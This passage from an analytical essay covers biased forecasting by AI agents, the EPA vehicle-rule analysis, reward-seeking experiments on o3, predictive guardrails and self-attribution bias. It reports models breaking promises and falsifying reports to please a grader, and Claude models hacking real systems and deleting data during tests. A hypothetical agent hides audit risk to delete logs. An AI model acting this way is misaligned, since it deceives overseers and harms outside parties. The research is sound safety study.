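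The number of years of fuel savings counted matters even more than the price of fuel. Suppose the limits lead a manufacturer to sell a car that costs $1,500 more and saves $400 of fuel a year for 15 years. Ignoring discounting, the owner gains $4,500. If only the first 2.5 years count, the fuel savings are worth $1,000 and the owner loses $500.

There is a serious argument for counting fewer years. Buyers often turn down cars that would save them money. If they are overlooking fuel costs, a rule that leads them to the efficient car gives them the whole saving. But they may dislike something else about the car, such as weaker acceleration or the need to charge it, which could cancel out most of the saving.

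EPA thinks both explanations are probably partly true. It defends the scenarios as "a form of a bounding exercise", in which counting all the fuel probably overstates the cost of repeal and counting only 2.5 years of it probably understates the cost. In the notice of the repeal, Federal Register (2026), the agency adds that it did not rely on the analysis to justify its decision, which it based on its reading of the law.

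This is a fair defence of showing both results, though the choice of 2.5 years is open to dispute. Joshua Linn, an economist whose research EPA had cited in its draft, told Chemnick (2025, *Inside EPA’s analysis for killing the endangerment finding*) that his work supported seven years, and that using this figure would roughly triple the lost fuel savings. In the final analysis, EPA accepted that 2.5 years was at the low end of the evidence, but replied that the studies varied too widely to prefer any one.

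The four scenarios also leave out possibilities that would count against repeal. EPA tested an oil price of $47 a barrel alongside a standard projection of $91, but nothing above $91. The totals stop in 2055, a year in which the repeal costs between $4 billion and $120 billion more than it saves, depending on the scenario. EPA did not put a dollar value on damage to the climate or to health in any scenario.

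That last omission helps explain why EPA reversed its findings on vehicle rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA found in 2024 that its newest vehicle rules would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion, and in 2026 it found net benefits from repealing its vehicle rules in three of four scenarios. It estimated that the 2024 rules would cut emissions by 8,225 million tonnes and that the repeal would add 8,300 million. The 2024 analyses put a dollar value on those emissions, and they also assumed tax credits for electric vehicles that Congress has since ended.

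The outside estimate of a loss above $700 billion also depends on the social cost of carbon. In the model used by Resources for the Future, which covers only cars and light trucks, manufacturers gain $864 billion from the repeal, consumers lose $170 billion, and climate damage costs $1.4 trillion. Without the climate damage, the repeal would produce a net gain of about $700 billion. Judging whether the repeal is worthwhile therefore requires settling the social cost of carbon first, which the EPA analysis avoids doing.

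### The appendix that EPA dropped

The draft analysis had contained a far more favourable estimate. Appendix B of EPA (2025) put the benefits of repeal at $157 billion to $444 billion a year and the costs at $5 billion to $8 billion. The most favourable scenario elsewhere in the draft gave a net gain of $31 billion a year.

Most of the benefit in the appendix came from letting people buy the vehicles they prefer. One of its two methods used the prices at which manufacturers trade emission credits. A company that sells too few electric cars can buy credits from one that sells more, so a high credit price suggests that buyers are hard to persuade. The appendix had to estimate the cost of making most American cars and light trucks electric at a time when only 1.5 percent were, so it extended this relationship far beyond past experience.

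Guillén and Chemnick report that the White House's regulatory office inserted the appendix, which filled 30 of the 63 pages, in the last days of its review of the draft. EPA left the appendix out of the final version. The draft had also assumed that gasoline would cost $1 a gallon less than an official projection, and diesel $0.25 less, which turned a loss of $350 billion into a gain of $160 billion. Commenters called this assumption arbitrary, and the final analysis used an official low-price projection instead.

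The appendix did identify a real error in the opposite direction. In 2021, when the government wanted stricter limits, EPA projected that electric cars would make up 16 percent of new cars in model year 2025. When EPA wrote the draft, the share had never passed 10 percent. Overestimating demand for electric cars makes stricter limits look cheaper, so the 2021 forecast also suited the government's policy.

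### How regulators' estimates have turned out

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' estimates for 28 rules with later findings. The regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated that of only three. An agency that wants to adopt a rule would benefit from underestimating its cost, so these results suggest that agencies don't always skew their estimates in their own favour.

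Total costs were often lower than estimated because a rule had less effect than the agency expected, for example because some firms did not comply. The agency may then have overestimated the benefits too, so the low costs are less reassuring than they look. EPA and the federal workplace-safety agency overestimated the cost of each unit of pollution or risk removed about as often as they underestimated it. New technology sometimes made compliance cheaper than expected.

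In *Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), the White House budget office compared benefits with costs for 47 rules. The agencies' original estimate of the ratio of benefits to costs was too high for 22 rules, too low for 14 and roughly accurate for 11. The errors tend to favour the agencies, but if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time.

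A stake in the result therefore doesn't prove that an estimate is biased. The evidence against the banks is stronger than the evidence against the EPA repeal because the size of the gain varied across loans and banks, and the estimates varied with it. Nobody has a similar comparison for the repeal, which is a single decision.

### Choosing assumptions, choosing results and misreporting

An agent that stood to gain from deleting the server logs could get a favourable answer from its simulation in several ways. For example, it could assume a conveniently low chance of an audit and give reasons for that figure, as EPA did for its 2.5-year assumption. A reviewer can test the assumption by changing the figure and running the simulation again.

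The agent could also run many simulations and report only the best. As with picking the top-scoring plan, the best result will be too high on average even if no single run is biased. Reporting gains without losses is another form of selection. The $1.3 trillion figure did come from EPA's analysis, but the announcement was misleading because it left out the losses. To catch both kinds of selection, a reviewer needs to see every run and the gains and losses behind each total.

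An agent misreports when it gives a figure it does not believe. Rerunning the simulation with that figure will only reproduce the agent's answer, so a reviewer would have to find out what the agent really estimated, perhaps from something it did for another purpose. For example, an agent that saves a private copy of the logs and then reports a negligible audit risk has acted as if the risk were higher than it reported.

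The interest rates in Germany are evidence of this kind, but not proof, because the staff who set them may have known things that the staff who built the risk model did not. A bank can therefore charge for a risk and leave it out of its capital estimate without anyone lying.

### What could give an AI agent a stake

Training can bias an AI agent's forecasts, much as shareholders or an election can bias a person's. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes behaviour that scores higher more likely. If the grader rewards finished tasks, a forecast that stops the agent from finishing lowers its score.

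Suppose an agent abandons a plan whenever it forecasts serious harm, which happens in three tasks out of ten. A finished task scores 1 and an abandoned one scores 0. The agent then averages 0.7, while one that never forecasts harm averages 1. Training will favour the second agent unless harm also lowers the score.

Punishment helps only if the grader can see the harm. Suppose half of the abandoned plans would really have done damage, and the grader would notice 5 percent of it because the rest comes to light much later. If L is the penalty, going ahead with one of these plans earns an average of

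1 − 0.5 × 0.05 × L

This stays above zero until L reaches 40. A designer who sets the penalty at 10, thinking that harm is ten times as important as finishing, will still train the agent to be too optimistic.

This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the grader. Training could strengthen a habit of making hopeful forecasts, much as the German banks' new estimates became too low with no sign that the banks had revised their old ones. A model that understands how its work is scored could go further and adjust its behaviour to whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking.

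Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs in which what the grader rewarded conflicted with what the developers wanted.

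They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The effect of the grader is then

gap = R(grader wants f, leaders want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leaders want f)

where R is how often the model shows behaviour f. The documents had to cover both parties. In early trials that described only one party's wishes, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing.

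In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

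In one example that Højmark and colleagues picked out, the late version recalled that the leaders considered any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would fail an honest answer because the code tests would not pass, so it made the promise and broke it. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to regulators, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

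A later version might simply have learned the documents better. To check this, the researchers used harmless questions about coding style and also tested conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

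They also tested a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on coding tasks where it could succeed by rewriting the tests. On one question of style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. None of the tests asked a model to forecast the consequences of its own plan, so applying the results to forecasts is an inference, though a reasonable one when a model expects its forecast to affect whether it can finish. An optimistic forecast would then serve the same purpose as the broken promise.

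The 9 percent figure is encouraging in one respect, because the late version mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A grader that rewarded accurate forecasts might have a similar effect, but it would need a way to identify them. In the server case it would have none until the audit two years later, so before then it could reward only forecasts that looked accurate.

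The German comparison suggests a direct way to test whether a model's stake in a plan biases its forecast. A reviewer could ask the model for the same forecast twice, telling it once that the answer will decide whether its plan goes ahead and once that the answer will have no effect. A lower estimate of risk when the plan depends on the answer would be evidence of bias. The test would work only if the model believed what it was told. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's wishes in the instructions, some models recognised the test and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see.

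## How well AI agents predict consequences and use the predictions

An agent can predict its plan's consequences badly even when it has nothing to gain from the plan, and a good prediction is useful only if the agent acts on it. Much of the evidence on both points comes from tests of predictive guardrails, which are safety checks based on such predictions.

### How a predictive guardrail works

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer. It is meant to catch harm that ordinary guardrails miss because the action looks safe at the time. In one example, an agent changes the computer's main version of Python to get a project running. The change breaks other services that relied on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system.

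In SafePred, a language model first extracts rules from an organisation's safety documents and merges any that overlap. Before each action, a world model, which is also a language model, reads the rules, the task, the agent's plan, the current screen, recent steps and the proposed action. It writes one forecast of how the screen will change and another of the later effects, such as a permanent obstacle. It then lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score is low enough, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and proposes another action.

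The world model forecasts later effects in a single judgement, because Chen and colleagues consider step-by-step simulation unreliable when the surroundings keep changing. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the rules. For example, a rule that the company must keep its access records would lead the model to predict an audit directly from the delete command. The model would otherwise have to predict the audit without any prompt.

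*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that operate a phone. The guardrail refuses openly harmful requests at the start. Before each tap, it predicts in words what the next screen will show, and it stops the task if it judges the result unsafe.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a work folder and later create a public link to it. A small neural network keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and scores the immediate and accumulated danger. The system then allows, holds or blocks the action. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 19 seconds for SafePred in the same tests.

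Stopping an agent is not always safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out that a car heading for an obstacle will crash if a guardrail merely refuses the agent's steering commands. Their guardrail learns from simulated outcomes and replaces a dangerous command with a safer one. In simplified form, it values a situation s as

V(s) = max over plans of [ min over t of ℓ(sₜ) ]

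where ℓ is the distance from failure, such as the gap between the car and the obstacle. The value is the closest the agent comes to failure under the best plan available, and a negative value means that no plan avoids failure. Unlike the sum V(a) used earlier, this formula never lets a large gain make up for a disaster.

### What the developers report

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent.

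| Test | Followed the rules, without and with SafePred | Completed the task, without and with SafePred |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm (computer tasks) | 87 and 99 percent | 22 and 35 percent |
| WASP (websites containing hostile instructions) | 55 and 98 percent | 63 and 98 percent |

A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules. The evidence on delayed harm, SafePred's main purpose, is also weaker than it appears in the table. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, the agent followed the rules 93.2 percent of the time without safeguards and 100 percent with SafePred. The percentages fit a set of 44 tasks, so the improvement is three tasks. With a general safety instruction, the agent also followed the rules 100 percent of the time, but it completed only 2 percent of the tasks, far fewer than with SafePred.

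Lin and colleagues tested SafePred on four other collections of agent runs, and it caught only 15 to 38 percent of the unsafe ones. They were promoting a rival guardrail, DreamGuard, so they had as much interest in a low figure as Chen and colleagues had in a high one. On new examples from the collection that supplied its training data, DreamGuard caught 96 percent of unsafe runs and wrongly stopped 4 percent of safe ones. On one of the other collections, it caught 77 percent and wrongly stopped 29 percent.

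Yu and colleagues tested SeerGuard on 150 dangerous phone tasks and 100 harmless ones. One of their measures is

S = w × (share of dangerous tasks refused) + (1 − w) × (share of harmless tasks completed)

where w is the weight on safety. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, SeerGuard raised S from 0.573 to 0.679 when w was 0.8, but lowered it from 0.703 to 0.668 when w was 0.5. These scores imply that the agent refused 69 percent of the dangerous tasks instead of 49 percent, and completed 65 percent of the harmless ones instead of 92 percent. By this measure, SeerGuard is worth adding to GPT-5.1 only if w is above about 0.57. Like the discount rate, w is a choice that the test cannot make. With Gemini 3.1 as the agent, SeerGuard improved the score at every weight tested.

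SeerGuard predicted the next screen fairly well. It correctly answered 76 percent of yes-or-no questions about that screen, compared with 83 percent for people.

### Forecasts as advice and forecasts that can block

Zhao and colleagues, who had no guardrail of their own, asked whether forecasts were responsible for results like these. They tested four models as agents in three settings. In the first, the agent received no forecast. In the second, it could ask for a forecast and could ignore it. In the third, a guardrail checked proposed actions and could block them. If it blocked an action, the agent had to propose another, which the guardrail also checked.

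The agents worked in two simulated environments. In one, they did digital office tasks, such as filing reports and making bookings, with limits on which tools, files and information they could use. The safety score, out of 100, fell when an agent broke those limits. A separate score measured how much of each task the agent completed.

| Agent | Safety: no forecast | Safety: advice | Safety: blocking | Completion: no forecast | Completion: advice | Completion: blocking |
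|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Advice made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe, though differences of two or three points may be due to chance. Blocking made all four safer, but GLM and GPT completed noticeably less of their work.

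Blocking did worse in the second environment, which contained household tasks such as cleaning an electric fan. The share of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20 to 33 percent for Gemini, fell from 28 to 21 percent for GLM, and changed little for the other two models.

Blocking also used more tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). On the digital tasks, it raised average use from about 135,000 to 850,000 tokens, or 6.3 times as many. On the household tasks, it used about three times as many.

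Using a different company's model to make the forecasts did not help. Blocking raised Qwen's safety score by 8 points when Qwen made its own predictions, but by only about 3 or 4 when Gemini or DeepSeek made them. Advice from either of the other models lowered the score by about 5 points or more.

One household run shows how a correct warning can fail to prevent harm. The agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked this and recommended switching off the strip, which the simulation didn't allow. The agent then proposed pouring again with the strip still on. The forecast included this, but this time the model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the agent poured and the run failed its safety check. Letting an agent retry until an action passes favours actions whose risk the model underestimates, much like the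 optimizer's curse.

### Why high accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao and colleagues tested the forecasts separately by giving seven models recordings of earlier runs. Each model had to predict whether the current action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The later action was up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and up to three in the household tasks.

Suppose that 5 of 100 actions are risky. A model that labels every action safe is right 95 times but misses every risk. A second model that catches 4 of the 5 risky actions but raises 10 false alarms is right only 89 times, yet it would be a much better guardrail unless false alarms were very harmful. The share of risky actions that a model catches is its recall, which is 0 percent for the first model and 80 percent for the second.

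Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in several models, whose accuracy stayed fairly steady as they looked further ahead while their recall fell sharply after the first action. But Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers trained to simulate agents' surroundings, had fairly stable recall when it judged later actions directly. Supplying the full safety rules also helped some models recognise risks. However, the tests covered only six actions, which is a short horizon for a guardrail that has to anticipate an audit two years away.

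### What happens when the forecast is wrong or the agent ignores it

Zhao and colleagues then altered what the blocking guardrail sent back to the agent. In one version, they replaced its explanation with unrelated text but kept its judgement of whether the action was risky. In another, they reversed both the explanation and the judgement. They also carried out the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result instead of a forecast. The scores below are for Qwen on the digital tasks.

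| What the guardrail used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation, same judgement | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed forecast had the highest safety score because the agent did so little. A guardrail that blocks actions it predicts to be safe will block most ordinary work. An agent that cannot run commands will not delete any logs, but it will not run the backup either. With Gemini as the agent, the reversed forecast gave a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. A safety score published without a completion score could therefore make a useless guardrail look excellent.

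Zhao and colleagues conclude from the test with unrelated explanations that safety can improve even when the agent doesn't use the forecast properly. That is right for Qwen, but it is not surprising, because the guardrail could still block risky actions in this version. The lack of a relevant explanation seems to have mattered more for finding another way to do the task. For Gemini, unrelated text lowered both safety and task completion, which suggests that the forecast's content did affect its decisions.

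Real results from the separate copy raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 but made little difference to safety for Qwen and GLM. All three still committed violations. Testing one action shows what that action does, but an agent can still go wrong several steps later.

Agents also made poor use of forecasts when they were free to ignore them. They requested a forecast in 25 to 47 percent of digital tasks and in at most 16 percent of household tasks. On the digital tasks, they changed their next action about nine times in ten after receiving a forecast, but the recorded rate of replacing an unsafe action with a safe one was only 0 to 20 percent. Some agents took a favourable forecast as reassurance. One requested a forecast before filing a compliance report that it could not withdraw, received a risk score of zero and filed the report. The evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

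Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, found similar problems even when the simulator was exact. They gave nine models games, navigation tasks and robot tasks, and let them try out actions in a copy of the environment first. GPT-5 used the copy in 21 percent of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47 to 48 percent. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. Requiring models to simulate before acting lowered average success further.

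A perfect simulator correctly predicts the result of any action the agent tries, so these failures came from how the agents used it. Some kept revising their plans without making progress. Others misread the results or lost track of the task. Agents succeeded less often in runs with more simulations, although this may be partly because they simulated more when a task was hard. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several possibilities and comparing them, since agents tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. The models they tested are now old, but GPT-5 improved from 77 to 89 percent with simulation on a game about crossing a frozen lake, so simulation can help a capable model on a suitable task.

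### Simulating the effects of advice on society

People also ask language models for advice on policy and business, where the consequences depend on the reactions of many other people. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such advice safer by simulating its possible consequences. A language model lists events that the advice could cause, then events that those could cause, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and how soon it might happen. It then describes how the events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners, and the model giving the advice rewrites its answer to account for those effects.

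GPT-4o compared the rewritten answers with answers from other methods. On one set of harmful requests, it chose the simulation method's answers over those from a method in which several models debate 92 percent of the time. On a set with longer and more deceptive requests, the simulation method won 54 percent of comparisons and lost 25 percent.

These results measure which answer GPT-4o preferred, not whether the predicted events would have happened. A model might give more careful advice after reading any list of possible disasters, even if the list is wrong. The researchers compared a simulation with real events only once, using the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and reduced its pollution only then. The researchers wrote a request for help with such software, leaving out names and dates. The model first gave instructions,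 but it advised against the idea after the simulation predicted investigations and public anger.

This is weak evidence of foresight. The model had very probably read about the scandal during training, and removing the names would not erase what it had learned. The researchers also chose a case in which the advice was plainly dishonest and the consequences were severe. A useful test would include many policies, including some that turned out well, and compare the predicted effects with later records, as economists did with growth forecasts for European austerity.

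Sun and colleagues examined the simulated chains of events for errors. Of the errors they identified, 72 percent were mistakes about cause and effect and only about 1 percent were factual. Most of the errors were therefore in predicting what an event would lead to, which is the purpose of the simulation.

### How well language models forecast events

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are approaching the best human forecasters at predicting real events. But an agent choosing an action needs to predict what will happen if it acts and if it does not, and we can observe only one of these outcomes in the real world.

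Lee and colleagues tested 24 models on simulated worlds. They paused each world, gave the models a written report on it and asked what would happen next. They then ran each world forward about 1,000 times with different random events to estimate the true probabilities.

In one test, AI models forecast new infections in an epidemic spreading through a simulated region of 5,000 people, with and without a vaccination campaign. All 23 models that answered every vaccination question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. For the epidemic without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 AI models beat a standard textbook epidemic model that used the same report they did.

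The models did worse in a strategy game with five competing civilisations. On questions where the outcome was uncertain, none beat a forecast based on how often similar events had happened in other games. When the researchers revealed something that happened later in the game, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but often by the wrong amount. Their forecasts of the distant future were also too confident. For quantities 150 turns ahead, the models gave levels that the actual values should have exceeded at most 25 percent of the time, but the values exceeded them 56 percent of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States.

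In a city simulation, the models greatly overestimated the probability of rare events. Their average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent, while the true probability averaged 1.5 percent. Part of the overestimate comes from selecting only rare events, since errors in forecasting such events are more likely to be too high than too low. But a server agent that made the same error would keep the logs for the wrong reason, because it would treat a 1.5 percent chance of an audit as 5 percent or more.

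More capable models generally forecast better across the three worlds. Lee and colleagues ran most models with the least reasoning the settings allowed, so the results may understate what the models can do with more time to reason.

### How well agents predict their own success

In these worlds, the models forecast events they had no part in. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the success of work done by another copy of themselves. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success, once before the work began and once after reading the finished code.

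The last two columns below give the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after reading the code | Separation before the work | Separation after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35 percent | 73 percent | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 percent | 77 percent | 0.53 | 0.51 |
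| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 percent | 61 percent | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were far too optimistic. The reviewing copies read the code as another agent's work, so their optimism does not come from self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action more highly when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Reading the code did not help them identify the failures and may have made them worse at doing so, although the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the copy that saw only the task identified a specific difficulty and estimated a 45 percent chance of success. The copy that saw the code found it convincing and estimated 82 percent, but the code failed.

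More capable agents would solve more tasks, which would narrow the gap between their estimated and actual success rates even if they got no better at recognising which of their attempts had failed. Recognising individual failures matters more for a guardrail than estimating the average success rate correctly.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. The share of failed attempts given an estimated chance of success of 70 percent or more fell from 72 to 45 percent. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more for failures than for successes, though this too could be chance. For GPT, they fell about equally for both, so the reviewer became more cautious but no better at telling failures from successes. Adjusting GPT's original estimates with a simple formula fitted to past results corrected the overconfidence better than asking it to look for bugs.

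Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for giving confidence estimates at each step of a task that matched whether it eventually succeeded. In a text-based household game, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed tasks as well as before. This works when the outcome arrives soon enough to train on. If a server agent's training runs ended once the backup had finished, it would learn to be confident about deleting logs, because any harm that appeared later would not be counted.

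## How AI models judge their own actions

The reviewing models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident even though they read the code as another agent's work. An agent that checks a plan in the same conversation where it wrote it has a further problem, because it is already committed to going ahead. Researchers have measured this effect in short experiments that change only where an action appears in the conversation. A related pattern appeared in 2026, when several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests and kept finding reasons to treat those systems as part of the exercise.

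### One action, two ratings

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions for risk or correctness. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In another version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the last version, the model wrote the action and rated it in a single reply.

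Comparing these versions reveals any self-attribution bias. For a single action, the shift is

Δ = r(own turn) − r(fresh conversation)

where r is a rating from 0 to 10. Both ratings concern the same action, so its quality cancels out. A positive Δ in a rating of correctness, or a negative one in a rating of risk, means that the model went easier on itself.

In one test, Khullar and colleagues had models fix real software bugs and rate how correct the fixes were, then ran each project's own tests to see which fixes worked. They scored the ratings by AUROC, the measure Kaddour and colleagues used, which is the chance that a working fix is rated above a failing one. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the code appeared as the model's earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. The ratings therefore put about 1 in 100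 pairs of working and failing fixes in the wrong order in a fresh conversation, and about 11 in 100 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply.

Most of the loss came from bad code. Models raised the ratings of their own fixes more when the fixes failed than when they worked, so the bias was largest where a check is most useful.

A score of 0.99 also suggests that these fixes were easy to judge. On harder tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers did little better than guessing even in a fresh conversation. A fresh conversation can remove self-attribution bias, but it can't give a model the ability to recognise bad code.

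The bias also affected decisions. The researchers planted comments in software projects to make models write insecure code, then took the cases where this worked and asked the models whether to approve the code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented the code as the model's own work. In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

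Suppose the server agent holds back any action that it rates 6 or higher for risk. It might rate deleting the access logs 7 in a fresh conversation but 4 right after proposing it. With the lower rating, the deletion would go through, even though the agent has learned nothing new about the logs.

### What sets the bias off

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its ratings. When the code stayed in the user's turn, average ratings usually moved by less than half a point, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The large shifts occurred when the code appeared in the model's own turn.

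They were also largest when the model had actually written the code. When a model rated another model's code, the separation stayed at 0.99 even when the code was presented as the rater's own. This could mislead developers, who often test a safety check on a fixed collection of recorded actions. A model could score 0.99 on that collection and then 0.89 when it reviews its own work.

The effect was not universal. Seven of the ten models rated essays they had not written more harshly, on average, when the essays were presented as their own. Google's Gemma 3 showed the largest drop, at 2.4 points. But in 200 computer-use scenarios that the models also had not written, such as handling a suspicious email, ratings often still shifted in the models' favour.

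Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of code, and found that longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Where it did, they suspect that the extra text made the action look less like something the model had just produced.

Researchers compare the effect to how people come to prefer an option because they chose it. In a simpler test, models rated every answer to a multiple-choice question, picked one, and then rated them all again. They rated the answer they had picked higher the second time.

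### Self-preference

Self-attribution bias is easy to confuse with self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs when comparing them with others. A model choosing the better of two summaries may pick the one it wrote, even if neither is labelled with its author. Khullar and colleagues review earlier research that links this preference to models' recognition of their own text and their familiarity with it. Models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. Some also favour text from other models in the same family.

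Self-preference can be justified, because a stronger model's summary may really be better. Differences in quality cannot explain self-attribution bias, since the model rates identical text. The distinction also matters when trying to remove the bias. Moving a plan to a fresh conversation removes the sign that the model wrote it but leaves the style unchanged, so a copy of the server agent might still prefer its own plan to a rival's.

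Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and did not study agents that work for hours. The Claude incidents involved such agents but were not experiments.

### Four incidents with Claude models

Before releasing its models, Anthropic tests how well they can attack computer systems. In a typical exercise, a model has to find secret information on a fictional company's network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes incidents in which the models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released versions.

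| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| An internal research model | Broke into a company's system, then stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and deleted data | A real company, but part of the exercise |
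| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine after trying to abandon the task | Part of the exercise |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, and each of the other incidents involved a single run. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious.

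The early version of Opus 4.6 is the least concerning. It had accidentally made its task impossible, recognised this and tried to stop, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times. Even so, its reasoning never addressed whether it had permission to enter the other machine.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's first account was more favourable to the models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July before the Opus 4.6 case was discovered, called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the models had followed their instructions while holding a false belief about their surroundings, which was arguably reasonable because the instructions had caused it. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest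 of the three, had stopped when it recognised a real company.

Some details in the July account already fit this view poorly. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

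By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had reported two faults in the models as preliminary findings: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to keep a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment confirmed both, calling them "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also conceded that the July account had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

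Motivated reasoning had appeared in earlier models too. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 described fixing prices with competitors as unethical, then justified it. Similarly, some agents in *Trilemma* came to call a misleading statement truthful.

A separate incident suggests that the false instruction was not the only cause. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

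### The same evidence, with and without the history

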